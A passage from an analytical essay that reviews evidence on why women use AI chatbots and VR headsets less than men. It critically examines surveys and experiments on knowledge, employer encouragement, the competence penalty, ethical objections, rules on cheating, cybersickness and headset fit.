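3. For each factor, multiply the difference between women's and men's averages by the factor's link with use in the second model, that is, among people who are alike in everything else.
4. The products add up to the fall in the gap, so dividing each product by the fall gives that factor's share.

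If women scored one point lower than men on knowledge, and each point of knowledge went with 8 percentage points more use, knowledge would account for 8 percentage points of the gap in use. If women also scored half a point lower on trust, and each point of trust went with 2 percentage points more use, trust would account for 1 percentage point. A factor accounts for none of the gap if women and men have the same average score on it, even if it strongly affects use.

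In the real data, knowledge accounts for about 74% of the fall in the gender gap that remained after adjusting for demographics. Privacy and trust account for about 13%, and benefits and risks for another 13%. If the factors together close the gap, knowledge accounts for about 8 of the original 12.5 points, and each of the other two groups for a little over 1.

Privacy probably contributes almost nothing to its group's share. Women and men had the same average score on the risk of data breaches (5.71 out of 7) and almost the same on the abuse of their data (5.79 and 5.77), although the economists write that men worry less about privacy. They differed instead in how much they trusted AI compared with a human. Women trusted it less than men did in all five areas the survey covered, most clearly in medicine (2.45 against 3.09).

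Men put the chance of losing their job to AI at 11% on average and women at 8%, which also counts against the idea that women are warier because they fear for their work. These averages seem to include people without a job, probably counted as zero, so women's figure may be lower partly because fewer of them were employed.

### Knowledge may follow use

The economists warn that their results are not necessarily causal, because knowledge and use go together. This caveat deserves more attention than the 74% usually gets. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT is unlikely to rate their knowledge of AI tools at 6, and a daily user is unlikely to choose 1. In the model, each extra point of self-rated knowledge is associated with 2.4 times the odds of having used AI, but that knowledge may be a result of using AI rather than the reason for it.

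Still, trying AI can't explain the whole difference in knowledge. The gap in use was 13 percentage points, so having used AI at all would need to raise a person's rating by about 5 points (0.69 ÷ 0.13) to create the 0.69-point gap in knowledge, on a scale that spans only 6 points. Men must also have rated themselves higher for other reasons. They may have used AI more often, read more about it, or simply been more confident, and there is some evidence that men overclaim knowledge of AI.

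Knowledge also explains the gender gap in weekly use less completely. After adjustment for demographics, men's odds of using AI every week were 1.76 times women's. Adjusting for knowledge as well reduced this ratio to 1.30, which is not statistically significant, but the survey included only about 137 weekly users, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

In February 2026, according to Pew Research Center, 55% of men and 41% of women had heard a lot about AI, and 48% of men and 38% of women had heard a lot about chatbots. Yet the gap in ever using a chatbot had shrunk to 3 points. If lack of awareness had kept women from trying chatbots in 2024, it was no longer stopping many of them.

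Confidence may matter more for how often people use chatbots. Pew found that 22% of men and 15% of women were extremely or very confident using them, a gap of about d = 0.26, close to the gap in daily use (d = 0.22). But practice builds confidence, so the causal direction is no clearer than it is for knowledge. Neither the confidence question nor the knowledge question measures skill, which would require a test.

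Researchers can test whether knowing more about AI leads people to use it by giving them information and measuring their use afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), a survey of 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect. Women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT. Telling workers how experts assessed the tool changed their beliefs but had little effect on whether they used it.

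This is evidence against the idea that people hold back because nobody has told them what AI can do. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they don't know how to use it, since an expert's assessment doesn't teach people to write prompts. Many of the Danish workers said they needed training, or that their employer restricted the tool.

### What remains when everyone gets access

Otis and colleagues used two experiments in Kenya to test whether the gap would disappear if women and men had the same chance to use AI. In the larger one, they offered more than 17,000 adults guidance on getting ChatGPT. Women were still 13.1% less likely than men to adopt it, eWeek reports. In the other, 640 small-business owners got a GPT-4-based AI adviser on WhatsApp, and women were 14% less likely to ask it for advice. That experiment's main purpose was to find out whether AI advice raises revenues and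 profits, which is the subject of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

Both figures are relative differences. If 50% of the men had accepted the offer of ChatGPT, a rate 13.1% lower among women would be about 43%, a gap of 6 or 7 percentage points. That is smaller than most of the gaps in surveys from the same period, but we should not attribute the whole difference to the offer. Its effect should be measured against the gap among similar Kenyans who received no offer.

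The Kenyan results make it unlikely that access alone explains the gap, but knowledge and confidence could still explain much of it. An offer of help doesn't give people experience with the tool or time to try it. Solène Delecourt, one of the researchers, told the business newsletter Charter that women may have less time to experiment because they do more of the housework and childcare, and that first attempts with a chatbot often disappoint. She also suspects that many people think of AI as a male technology, which could make women feel that they don't belong.

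Delecourt said she was speculating. Her second suggestion has some indirect support from the Shorenstein Center's analysis of American news, which found that headlines about AI named men 14.6 times as often as women and that articles cited men as experts 4.3 times as often. It would take an experiment to show whether such coverage puts women readers off.

### Encouragement from employers

The Shorenstein Center found that, among employed Americans, women were less likely than men to report having AI training, mentoring or encouragement to use AI at work. Both women and men who had this support used AI more, were more confident with it and saw more value in it.

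McKinsey (2026) reports, from its annual *Women in the Workplace* study with LeanIn.Org, that managers had encouraged 33% of entry-level men to use AI but only 21% of entry-level women. McKinsey also reports that 37% of entry-level women think AI will improve their career prospects, compared with 60% of all employees. The second comparison mixes gender with seniority, so it is weaker evidence of a gender gap.

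A 12-point difference in encouragement could explain much of the gender gap in using AI at work. If encouragement made people 30 percentage points more likely to use AI at work, a figure chosen only for illustration, the difference would create a gender gap of almost 4 points (0.12 × 30). The whole gap in using chatbots for work was 5 points in Pew's survey. But managers may mostly encourage people who already talk about AI, in which case some of the encouragement results from use.

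The Danish evidence is a little better on this point because it covers what firms do as well as what workers remember. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked two surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to employers' records. Where firms encouraged chatbots, provided their own models or offered training, more workers used them and the gaps between demographic groups were narrower. But firms choose their own policies, and those that promote AI may differ from others in ways that also affect who uses it.

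Encouragement also has limits. Ethier reports that Cranney, Delecourt and Koning argue that the gap shrinks as people become familiar with AI but will not close by itself because of organisational and social frictions. One possible friction is that colleagues think less of women who use AI.

### The competence penalty

Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu studied 28,698 software engineers at a large technology company in 2024. The company had installed an AI coding assistant on every work device and promoted it to everyone. According to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), 9% of the men and 5% of the women had used it after a month, and 43% of the men and 31% of the women had used it after a year. The gap grew from 4 to 12 percentage points, but the ratio of the men's rate to the women's fell from 1.8 to 1.4. Among engineers who used the assistant, women sent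 a median of 222 prompts and men sent 327.

These women were professional engineers with the same tool as the men, so ignorance of computers or lack of access can't explain much of the gap. The researchers suspected a "competence penalty", meaning that people who use AI look less able to do the work themselves. They asked 1,026 engineers to review the same piece of Python code, but varied whether the supposed author was a man or a woman and whether the author had used AI. The reviewers rated the author's competence on an 11-point scale.

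The averages below are calculated from the figures that Çıtak reports, on the assumption that the four groups were of equal size.

| Supposed author | Without AI | With AI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 6.98 | 6.57 | 0.41 |
| Woman | 6.63 | 5.80 | 0.83 |

Reviewers rated the code about equally good with and without AI, so they were judging the person rather than the work. They also rated the woman lower when she had not used AI.

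This experiment provides strong evidence of a penalty for using AI, but it doesn't clearly establish that the penalty is larger for women. Women's ratings fell by 0.42 points more than men's, and the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.5, so the true difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.9. Gai told HR Reporter (*‘Competence penalty’*) that a man's rating stays the same when he uses AI, but men's ratings fell by 0.41 points, and a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance.

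Reviewers who used the assistant themselves didn't penalise AI use, whereas those who didn't use it took off 0.90 points. Men who didn't use it took off even more when judging women, 1.79 points. If the penalty comes from people who have never used AI, it should fade as more of them start.

### How much of the gap the penalty explains

A penalty can reduce women's use only if women expect it. In a third study, 919 engineers rated from 1 to 7 whether their manager would think less of their coding ability for using AI. Women averaged 1.96 and men 1.75, so most engineers of both sexes were not very worried. Only 33% of those who expected a serious penalty used the assistant, compared with 61% of those who expected almost none, but few engineers can have expected a serious penalty.

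The multiplication used in the decomposition gives an idea of how much this matters. Each extra point of expected penalty went with a fall of 0.27 in the log odds of using the assistant:

0.21 × 0.27 ≈ 0.06

The company-wide gap between men and women after a year, 43% against 31%, is about 0.52 in log odds. The expected penalty would explain roughly a tenth of that gap, or about a fifth at the upper end of the researchers' confidence interval. This estimate is rough because it combines the survey with the company's records, and some engineers may not have admitted fearing their manager's opinion. Even so, "fear of judgment" looks like a small part of why these women used the assistant less.

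In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) also found the penalty for using AI, but no difference between women and men. Participants read descriptions of employees who got help from AI, a colleague or nobody, and rated the AI users lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than the others. Reif told PsyPost that the team compared 384 descriptions with different ages, jobs and genders, and was surprised that the penalty appeared regardless of all three.

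Both results may be right. Gai's team studied coders at one company, where women are a minority and have more reason to prove themselves, while Reif's team described people in many kinds of job. But the extra penalty for women in the coding experiment could be close to zero, so chance could explain the disagreement equally well.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) shows that the penalty applies to real workers as well as imaginary employees. In this experiment, workers relied on AI less because of how they thought an HR manager would evaluate them. Some of them later ranked 20 real workers and earned money for predicting who would do well in the next job. Each profile showed how accurate the worker had been and how much they had used AI. The rankers marked down heavy users of AI, though they had just faced the same kind of evaluation themselves. The profiles gave them no reason to treat women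 and men differently, so the result is about AI users in general.

The most quoted evidence of a double standard comes from job applications. *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026) reports an experiment in which people were more likely to call the woman's résumé weak, while the man's had a 97% approval rating. *When AI Met Gender* (Seo and Chung) cites what is probably the same experiment and adds that British evaluators were twice as likely to question the woman's competence.

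Comparing two identical AI-written résumés shows that evaluators treated the woman worse, but not that AI was the reason. In the coding experiment, the woman also got lower ratings without AI. The gender gap was 0.77 points among coders who had used AI, but AI accounted for only 0.42 points of it, so comparing only those coders would have made its effect look about twice as large as it was.

Seo and Chung say women face a double bind, because they fall behind if they don't use AI and lose credit if they do. They conclude that the gap in use can't be entirely due to confidence and is certainly not due to competence. Their point about confidence is reasonable, given that a gap persisted among trained engineers. But none of these studies tested how well women and men use AI, so no one has shown that competence plays no part.

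### Why worry about society is harder to explain this way

A woman who lacks training or has a critical manager has a reason to use AI less, or to avoid mentioning that she uses it. These problems give her much less reason to expect AI to harm the country, yet women are less optimistic than men about AI's effects on society by about the same margin as they are about its effects on themselves.

Lack of awareness can't explain most of the gender gap in optimism about AI either. In Pew's survey, 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society, and men were 11 points more likely than women to expect one. About 48% of adults had heard a lot about AI. In the most extreme case, all the optimists would be in that group, so a third of its members (16 ÷ 48) and nobody else would be optimistic. Since women were 14 points less likely than men to have heard a lot, awareness would then account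 for less than 5 points of the 11-point gap (0.14 × 33). The real contribution is probably much smaller.

The gaps among AI experts and among teenagers also count against an explanation based on awareness.

Gai told HR Reporter that the women engineers in the study had no objection to the coding assistant and felt it made them more productive, but still didn't use it. Many American women, by contrast, use chatbots without expecting much good from AI.

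## Ethical and social objections as explanations

Some researchers believe that women use AI less than men partly because many women object to its effects on workers, the climate or mental health, or because using it seems unfair to people who don't. Their caution would then be a moral judgement rather than a lack of skill, and training or encouragement would do little to change it.

Objections could produce a gender gap in use if more women than men object, or if women are more likely than men to act on their objections.

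### Worry and use in the UK

The most ambitious study of this idea is *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, by Fabian Stephany and Jedrzej Duszynski. They analysed the answers of 9,172 UK adults to a government survey in 2023 and 2024. In 2024, 14.7% of women and 20.4% of men used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week, a gap of 5.7 percentage points (d of about 0.22).

The survey, described in the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, asked people to choose up to three of the greatest risks AI poses to society. The table compares people who named different risks in 2024. The first two columns are calculated from the size of each group and the share of women in it.

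| Risk named | Women who named it | Men who named it | Weekly use among these women | Weekly use among these men | Gap in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 11% | 9% | 13.9% | 33.4% | 19.5 points |
| Data privacy | 23% | 26% | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 points |
| Climate | 8% | 9% | 18.7% | 27.8% | 9.1 points |
| Job displacement | 40% | 36% | 11.9% | 18.7% | 6.9 points |
| Bias | 12% | 15% | 15.8% | 22.2% | 6.4 points |
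| Disinformation | 28% | 29% | 12.4% | 16.0% | 3.6 points |
| Accountability | 20% | 22% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 1.9 points |
| Everyone | | | 14.7% | 20.4% | 5.7 points |

The gender gap in AI use is widest among people who named mental health as a risk. The first version of the paper put this gap at 16.8 points and attributed the wide gaps among worried people to "substantial decreases in AI use among women". That explanation doesn't fit the mental health figures, because women who named this risk used AI almost as much as women in general, while men who named it used AI far more than men in general. Women who named the climate as a risk used AI more than the average woman. The explanation works better for privacy, where women's use was about 3 points below the average for women and men's was slightly above the average for men.

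It is unclear why men who named mental health as a risk use AI so much. They may have noticed the risk because they use chatbots a lot. People who named it were also younger than average, but a rough calculation suggests that their age would raise use by only a couple of points. Only about a tenth of respondents named mental health, and without them the overall gender gap would still be about 4.4 points.

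Women were not generally more likely than men to name the risks in the table. Stephany and Duszynski averaged the first four into an index of perceived risk, and the figures above imply an average of about 0.20 out of 1 for both women and men. The index could therefore help explain the gap in use only if the same worries reduced women's use more than men's.

The limit of three choices partly explains this. The answers show which risks people rank highest, but someone terrified of AI and someone mildly uneasy can choose the same three. Women were clearly less hopeful on another question. The UK government found that in 2023 their odds of expecting AI to have a positive effect on society were 44% lower than men's (d of about 0.32), after adjusting for education, region, ethnicity and whether people could explain AI.

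The choice of risks also favours the researchers' conclusion. Of the 11 AI risks in their results, the four in the index had the widest gender gaps in use. For six of the other seven, including disinformation and accountability, the gap was narrower than among all respondents, and for the seventh, bias, it was only slightly wider.

The study's most striking figure, a gap of 45.7 points, is for people who named mental health and said they could explain AI in detail. If the two answers were unrelated, this group would contain about 75 people, and the gap's margin of error would be roughly 20 points. The gap is also the largest of dozens that the researchers calculated for different combinations of traits, and the largest of many uncertain estimates is usually an overestimate. An appendix to the revised paper gives the gap as 48.9 points.

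### How well worry predicts use

The researchers used random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, to compare worry with other influences. Each tree splits people by their answers, such as whether they have a degree, and predicts how often the people on each branch use AI. The forest combines these predictions, and the researchers can then calculate how much each answer contributed to them.

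Stephany and Duszynski built separate forests for women and men in three age groups. Among people aged 18 to 35, the risk index was the second most important predictor for women and the fifth for men. Among those aged 36 to 50, it ranked first for both women and men. Among those over 50, it ranked first for women and second for men.

These rankings are weaker evidence than they appear:

- The forests predict use only modestly. Their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random frequent user above a random infrequent one, was between 0.61 and 0.70. Guessing would score 0.5.
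- Importance has no direction. A worry can help to predict use because worried people use AI less or because they use it more, as people who named the climate did.
- The chart in the first version treats low, medium and high digital literacy as three separate predictors. That divides literacy's importance between three bars, while the risk index has one bar to itself.

The first abstract of *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* also stated that the index explains 9% to 18% of the variation in use. Those percentages are actually the index's share of the total importance of all the predictors. If the predictors together explain little of the variation in use, an 18% share of their importance represents only a small part of that variation.

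### Comparing different people in 2023 and 2024

The study's third method tests whether people use AI more when they know more about it or are more optimistic about its effect on society. The survey questioned different people each year, so the researchers matched each 2023 respondent with 2024 respondents of the same gender, age, education and occupation. They then checked whether the 2024 respondent used AI more, and whether this was more common when that person also reported higher literacy or greater optimism.

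| Matches aged 18–35 in which the 2024 respondent used AI more | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Without higher literacy | 18% | 19% |
| With higher literacy | 31% | 46% |
| Without greater optimism | 14% | 22% |
| With greater optimism | 34% | 38% |

Among young people, higher literacy was associated with significantly more use only for men, and greater optimism only for women. Stephany and Duszynski take this to suggest that teaching people about AI could widen the gender gap, while greater optimism could narrow it.

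The figures on optimism offer little evidence of a difference between women and men. Optimism was associated with a rise of 20 points among young women and 16 among young men, and the researchers don't report testing whether these rises differ. In the first version's figures for all ages, the rises were 12 points for women and 13 for men. The gap for literacy is larger (13 points against 27), but it also needs testing.

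Matching also doesn't show whether optimism about AI leads people to use it. Two people of the same age and occupation can differ in many other ways, and someone may become optimistic about AI because they have started using it and like it.

The measure of optimism may also be flawed. The paper's appendix lists optimism about society and optimism about one's own life separately, but gives identical results for both, including the number of people (1,944, or 39% of respondents). According to the UK government's report on the 2024 survey, 43% expected AI to be good for society and 39% expected it to be good for them personally, so the appendix figures seem to belong to the personal question. This may be only a copying error in one table. But if the matched comparisons used the same answers, they are about self-interest and provide little evidence about concern for others.

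The first abstract called women's and men's perceptions of AI's consequences "the primary drivers" of unequal use. The revised paper describes the evidence much better. It calls the perceptions "associated with" the gap and includes the caveat that the matched comparisons don't establish causes.

### Objections that people state themselves

In March 2026, Lean In's *Women use AI less often at work and get less credit* reported on a survey that asked 1,015 US adults whether they had ethical reservations about AI. Among women, 22% said they did, compared with 16% of men (d of about 0.2). The margin of error is about 6 points, so this gap could be close to zero.

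Even if the gap is real, most women in the survey did not report such reservations. In the same survey, 33% of men and 27% of women used AI at work at least daily. If ethical reservations made people 30 percentage points less likely to use AI that often (an illustrative figure), they would account for about 2 points of the 6-point gender gap in daily use (0.06 × 30).

The 2023 UK survey included an experiment that tests concern about fairness more directly. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary uses of AI that differed in purpose, benefits and risks. They chose uses that might be biased against certain groups 43% of the time, and uses that might let someone steal personal information 38% of the time, where 50% would indicate no preference either way. Women were slightly more averse than men to both risks, according to the UK government.

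Because the researchers varied the risks, this is good evidence that women give fairness a little more weight. But respondents chose between two uses of AI by institutions, such as screening job applicants or detecting cancer. Someone who objects to biased hiring software may still be happy to use a chatbot for recipes.

### Cheating

Students face the more personal ethical question of whether using AI for their coursework is honest. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (2024), Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson surveyed 595 students at the Norwegian School of Economics between November 2023 and April 2024. About 76% of men and 61% of women used ChatGPT or similar tools at least occasionally.

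Women were more inclined to see using ChatGPT as cheating. 
Among men, 88% disagreed that using it as a learning aid was equivalent to cheating, compared with 77% of women (d ≈ 0.4). For using it to solve assignments, the figures were 64% and 50% (d ≈ 0.3). There was no gender gap in trust, with 63% of both women and men at least somewhat trusting an answer from ChatGPT about poverty in Denmark.

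It is less clear that views on cheating explain who uses AI. The 15-point gap in use fell to 0.8 points once the researchers controlled for many attitudes and experiences, including views on cheating, enjoyment and expected benefits. But some of these may result from using AI. The researchers also ran a lasso, a type of regression that drops predictors that add little. It dropped views on cheating but kept other predictors, including enjoyment, expected help with learning and beliefs about how many other students use AI.

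People can also fear being accused of cheating with AI without believing that using it is wrong. In a survey of 1,041 UK undergraduates by the higher education think tank HEPI (2025), women worried more than men about accusations of misconduct and about false or biased results. In the Lean In survey, 29% of women and 22% of men worried that other people would think they were cheating.

### Allowing and forbidding AI

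Carvajal and colleagues also tested how students respond to rules by asking them to imagine an eight-week course on environmental policy. Half the women and half the men, chosen at random, read that the professor explicitly allows ChatGPT during coursework, and the others read that the professor forbids it. The table shows how many said they were likely or very likely to use ChatGPT.

| Professor's rule | Men | Women | Gap |
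|---|---|---|---|
| Allows ChatGPT | 87.3% | 82.8% | 4.5 points |
| Forbids ChatGPT | 66.7% | 45.6% | 21.1 points |

The ban reduced intended use by about 21 points among men and 37 among women, so it widened the gap by 16.6 points. With about 150 students in each of the four groups, the true widening could be roughly 3 to 30 points. The researchers' claim that permission "completely closes" the gap is too strong, because the study could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points. On the standardised scale, the gap rises from about 0.2 under permission to 0.5 under a ban.

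The result also helps to separate different ethical objections. A professor's permission can make using ChatGPT fair to other students, but it doesn't reduce harm to the climate or to people who lose their jobs. If most of these women avoided AI because of its effects on society, they should have been reluctant even when the professor allowed it, yet more than four in five intended to use it. They seem to have held back when it was banned mostly to obey the rules, which is also the researchers' interpretation. Women's stronger response to the ban remained after the researchers adjusted for views on cheating and other attitudes to AI.

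These were business students on a degree programme with unusually high use of AI, so women who object to AI itself may be rarer among them than elsewhere. They were also responding to a hypothetical course. The school did publish clear guidelines on AI in December 2023, and students surveyed afterwards showed no gender gap in using AI "all the time". However, this was a small group of different students, and men were still more likely to pay for a subscription.

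Women with high admission grades appeared to be the most cautious. About 88% of women in the bottom 40% of admission grades used AI at least occasionally, compared with less than 55% of women in the top 60%. Men's use varied much less with grades. Women with top grades also reacted most strongly to the ban. But only 145 women reported a grade, or about 29 in each fifth of the range, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

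A newer survey suggests that the gap among students has lasted. *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that 59% of men and 44% of women at seven UK universities used AI regularly. About a third of the more than 6,000 students did not use AI for their studies at all, and the researchers describe some of them as "conscientious objectors". The article doesn't state how many objectors there are or whether most are women.

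### Whether women's lower use is a problem

Most research on the gender gap assumes that women should catch up with men. Carvajal and colleagues offer some of the best evidence for this view. They asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to rate imaginary graduates, and women with top grades scored 7.6% higher if their profile listed expertise in generative AI instead of Microsoft Office. Men with top grades gained nothing from it. In another experiment, two workers did equally good work, but one took six days and the other eight. 74% of managers chose the faster worker for promotion when they didn't know whether that worker had used AI, and 56% did when they knew the worker had.

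If these judgements carry over to real careers, cautious women could lose jobs and promotions to less cautious men. Small losses early in a career may also grow, because people who start using AI sooner have longer to get good at it. The first version of *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* adds that other women could be harmed too, because if companies train their models on how mostly male users behave, the models may work less well for everyone else.

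Other researchers reject men's use of AI as the standard for judging women's. *The GenAI gender gap in higher education* (2026) argues that every student should consider the reasons women students give for their caution: academic integrity, AI's accuracy and its effect on critical thinking. Treating caution as a defect could encourage everyone to use AI uncritically. The revised *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* takes a similar position and recommends reducing AI's harms as well as teaching people to use it.

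The Norwegian experiment clearly shows why men's use is a poor standard for women. Two-thirds of the men intended to use ChatGPT in a course that forbade it, and few people would want women to match that. More use isn't always better for the user, either. Managers rated men with average grades and AI expertise 11.1% lower than women with top grades and no AI expertise. If heavy use of AI weakens a student's learning, she could lose more from lower grades than she gains from listing AI expertise on her CV. Carvajal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such a loss.

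The case for abstaining also depends on the objection. A student who refuses to cheat achieves her aim of keeping her own work honest, whatever others do. A woman who gives up chatbots to protect the climate or other people's jobs has very little effect by herself, but may seriously harm her own career. She might do more good by using AI where it helps her and campaigning for stricter rules, though she may reasonably not want to take part in something she thinks is wrong.

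Some caution also comes from misunderstanding the rules. *Widely used but barely trusted*, a study of students in the UK, reports that home students, especially women, sometimes treat permitted uses of AI, such as getting an overview of a topic, as possible misconduct. These women gain nothing ethically by avoiding these uses, and clearer rules would help them without requiring anyone to care less about honesty.

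Objections to AI's wider effects are harder to answer with rules or promises. In the UK choice experiment, some respondents read about each risk together with a safeguard. Assuring them that personal information was safe raised the share who chose a use of AI from 38% to 46%, while assuring them that bias would be identified and reduced raised it only from 43% to 45%.

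## Sickness, headset fit and harassment as explanations for virtual reality

A chatbot does not make people nauseous, but a VR headset can. Cybersickness, the nausea, eye strain or disorientation that VR causes, could therefore explain part of the gender gap in acceptance of VR that has no counterpart in AI. The argument is short:

1. Women feel sicker in VR than men do.
2. People who feel sick in VR accept it less.
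3. Women therefore accept VR less than men do.

There is far more research on the first premise than on the second.

### Where the claim comes from

*The virtual reality head-mounted display Oculus Rift induces motion sickness* (Munafo, Diedrick and Stoffregen, 2017) made the first premise widely known. In each of two experiments, 18 men and 18 women played a game on an Oculus Rift headset for up to 15 minutes while seated. In the first, participants guided a ball towards an exit by moving their heads. About 22% felt sick, with no significant difference between women and men. In the second, participants moved through a horror game with a hand controller, and 14 of the women and 6 of the men felt sick.

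That is a gap of 44 percentage points, but the groups were so small that the true gap could be anywhere from about 15 to 73 points. The researchers attributed the gap to posture, because women's and men's bodies swayed differently before the sickness began. They called the headset "sexist in its effects", meaning that it affects women more, not that anyone designed it to.

### Eyes too close together for the headset

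In *Virtual Reality Is Sexist*, Stanney, Fidopiastis and Foster (2020) argued that the main problem is how the headset fits. Their explanation starts from interpupillary distance, the distance between the centres of the pupils, which averages 61.7 mm in women and 64.0 mm in men.

A headset has a lens in front of each eye, and the picture is clearest when each pupil lines up with the centre of its lens. Many headsets let the wearer adjust the distance between the lenses within a limited range. If a woman's pupils are 57 mm apart and the lenses can't move closer than 60.5 mm, she looks through the inner part of each lens. A lens bends light like a prism away from its centre. The image blurs and shifts, and her eyes have to turn slightly outwards to merge the two pictures into one. Doing this for long can cause eye strain, headaches and nausea.

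Stanney and colleagues used the HTC Vive, whose lens spacing adjusts from 60.5 to 74.4 mm and so doesn't fit about 35% of women and 16% of men. In their first experiment, 15 women and 15 men wore it for a 20-minute virtual rollercoaster ride, while 16 other people watched the same ride on a television. Everyone then rated 16 symptoms on the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire, on which a higher total means worse sickness.

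Before the ride, average scores were between 1 and 3. Right after it, among headset wearers, women averaged 52 and men 25. An hour later, the women still averaged 31, but the men were down to 3. Women and men who watched on television had few symptoms and did not differ from each other.

The lenses couldn't match the eyes of five of the women but matched those of all the men. In the researchers' model, poor fit was the best predictor of lasting sickness, followed by a history of motion sickness. But this result depends on very few people. Four of the five women had such a history and became extremely ill, while the fifth had none and recovered completely. The reported averages imply that the ten women whom the headset fit still scored about 47 straight after the ride, almost twice the men's average. Poor fit therefore can't explain most of the immediate difference in this experiment.

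### When the headset fits

For the second experiment, Stanney and colleagues recruited 120 people according to gender, headset fit and history of motion sickness, so the sample also included men with a poor fit. The table shows average sickness scores for 147 people, including the 30 headset wearers from the first experiment.

| Fit and history of motion sickness | Women, straight after | Men, straight after | Women, an hour later | Men, an hour later |
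|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good fit, low | 29 | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| Good fit, high | 40 | 33 | 7 | 6 |
| Poor fit, low | 47 | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| Poor fit, high | 54 | 32 | 30 | 1 |

Among people whose headsets fit well, women and men did not differ significantly, and on average both recovered within an hour. Only women with both a poor fit and a history of motion sickness were still clearly ill after an hour.

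When the headset fit well, women's sickness scores averaged 35 straight after the ride and men's 28, a d of about 0.2. The margin of error on this 7-point gap is about 14 points, so Stanney and colleagues go too far in concluding that we should not expect a gender difference when the headset fits. With a poor fit, the gap was 24 points. Poor fit probably widens the gap, but the 17-point difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of about 23 points.

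Another difficulty is that men with a poor headset fit were no sicker than other men. The researchers suggest that these men had a milder mismatch, since their pupils averaged 58.9 mm apart, compared with 57.5 mm for women with a poor fit. That is possible, but it would mean that a small extra mismatch has a large effect on sickness.

Gender had no significant effect in the study's final statistical model once it included headset fit and history of motion sickness. But the model also adjusted for how long people stayed in VR and whether they had a slow stomach rhythm, which often accompanies nausea. Both partly reflect sickness, so adjusting for them could hide a real gender difference.

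### What other studies find

*Are Modern Head-Mounted Displays Sexist?* (Grassini and Laumann, 2020) reviewed 24 experiments published between 2016 and early 2020. Five found more discomfort among women, seven found no difference and two had mixed results. The rest did not compare women's and men's sickness.

Grassini and Laumann also doubt that headset fit explains the sickness. The studies that found women sicker used Oculus headsets, and none used the Vive, although the Vive's lenses adjust over a narrower range. The objection is reasonable, but the test is weak because only three of the Vive studies compared sickness in men and women, with 82 participants in total.

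Counting studies for and against is misleading when most are small, so a meta-analysis is more informative. *A meta-analysis of the virtual reality problem* (Howard and Van Zandt, 2021) found a significant correlation of 0.21 between gender and VR sickness (equivalent to a d of about 0.43), with women getting sicker. An experiment with 18 women and 18 men would detect a difference of that size only about a quarter of the time, so we should expect many null results even if the difference is real. The meta-analysis also covered virtual scenes on ordinary screens, so its average isn't specific to headsets.

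One of the null results comes from Yip, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistered test of whether a virtual nose reduces cybersickness*. In Hong Kong, 16 women and 16 men explored a virtual forest on two separate days, and sickness increased at almost the same rate in both groups (d = 0.01). The preregistered test found that displaying a nose in the headset didn't help. But the comparison of women and men was exploratory, and the sample was far too small to rule out a difference of the usual size.

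In *Beyond the Lab*, the best recent study and a much larger one, Gottsacker, Bruder and colleagues (2026) had 263 owners of Meta Quest headsets take a virtual fairground ride at home. Women's scores on the symptom questionnaire rose by 12.3 points more than men's, after adjustment for age, familiarity with VR, susceptibility to nausea and whether people expected to feel sick. Women and men did not differ significantly on a second measure, a rating from 0 to 10 that they gave every 30 seconds during the ride.

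The table puts the main results on one scale. A positive d means that women were sicker. All figures except those in the last row are calculated from the reported results.

| Study | People | d | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munafo and colleagues, horror game | 36 | 1.1 | 0.3 to 1.9 |
| Stanney and colleagues, poor fit | 62 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| Gottsacker and colleagues, questionnaire | 263 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
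| Stanney and colleagues, good fit | 85 | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Yip and colleagues | 32 | 0.01 | −0.7 to 0.7 |

A true difference of about 0.3 would be compatible with every row, so these studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Kelly, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Gender differences in cybersickness*, likewise conclude from the literature that women get sicker, but only modestly. The first premise is probably true, though plenty of men get sicker than most women.

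The cause is less clear. Men may be less willing to admit symptoms, but women are also more likely to vomit at sea, by a ratio of about five to three, and that doesn't depend on what people admit. Another possible cause is experience with video games. *Usability, User Experience, and Acceptability of the Trail Making Test* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which the gender difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for gaming. In Stanney and colleagues' experiments, however, gaming didn't predict sickness, even though women played less than men.

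### Newer headsets

Newer headsets fit more women than the Vive did. Apple lists its Vision Pro as suitable for people whose pupils are 51 to 75 mm apart. The lenses of Meta's Quest 3 adjust from 58 to 71 mm, and those of the cheaper Quest 3S have three positions, at 58, 63 and 68 mm. By Stanney and colleagues' figures, about 15% of women have pupils less than 58 mm apart, but many of them are very close to that limit. The women whom the Vive didn't fit averaged half a millimetre below it.

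If poor fit were the main cause, the gender gap in sickness should therefore be shrinking. All the participants in Gottsacker and colleagues' study used Quest models with a 58 mm lens setting, yet women still reported more symptoms on the questionnaire. This suggests that fit isn't the whole explanation, although the researchers couldn't check whether participants had set their lenses correctly.

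### Whether sickness lowers acceptance

*Improvement of the Interaction Model Aimed to Reduce the Negative Effects*, a study of 50 people, concluded that sickness from using VR affects whether users accept it for rehabilitation. Sickness can explain a gender gap in acceptance only if it reduces women's acceptance more than men's, and the evidence on that is mixed.

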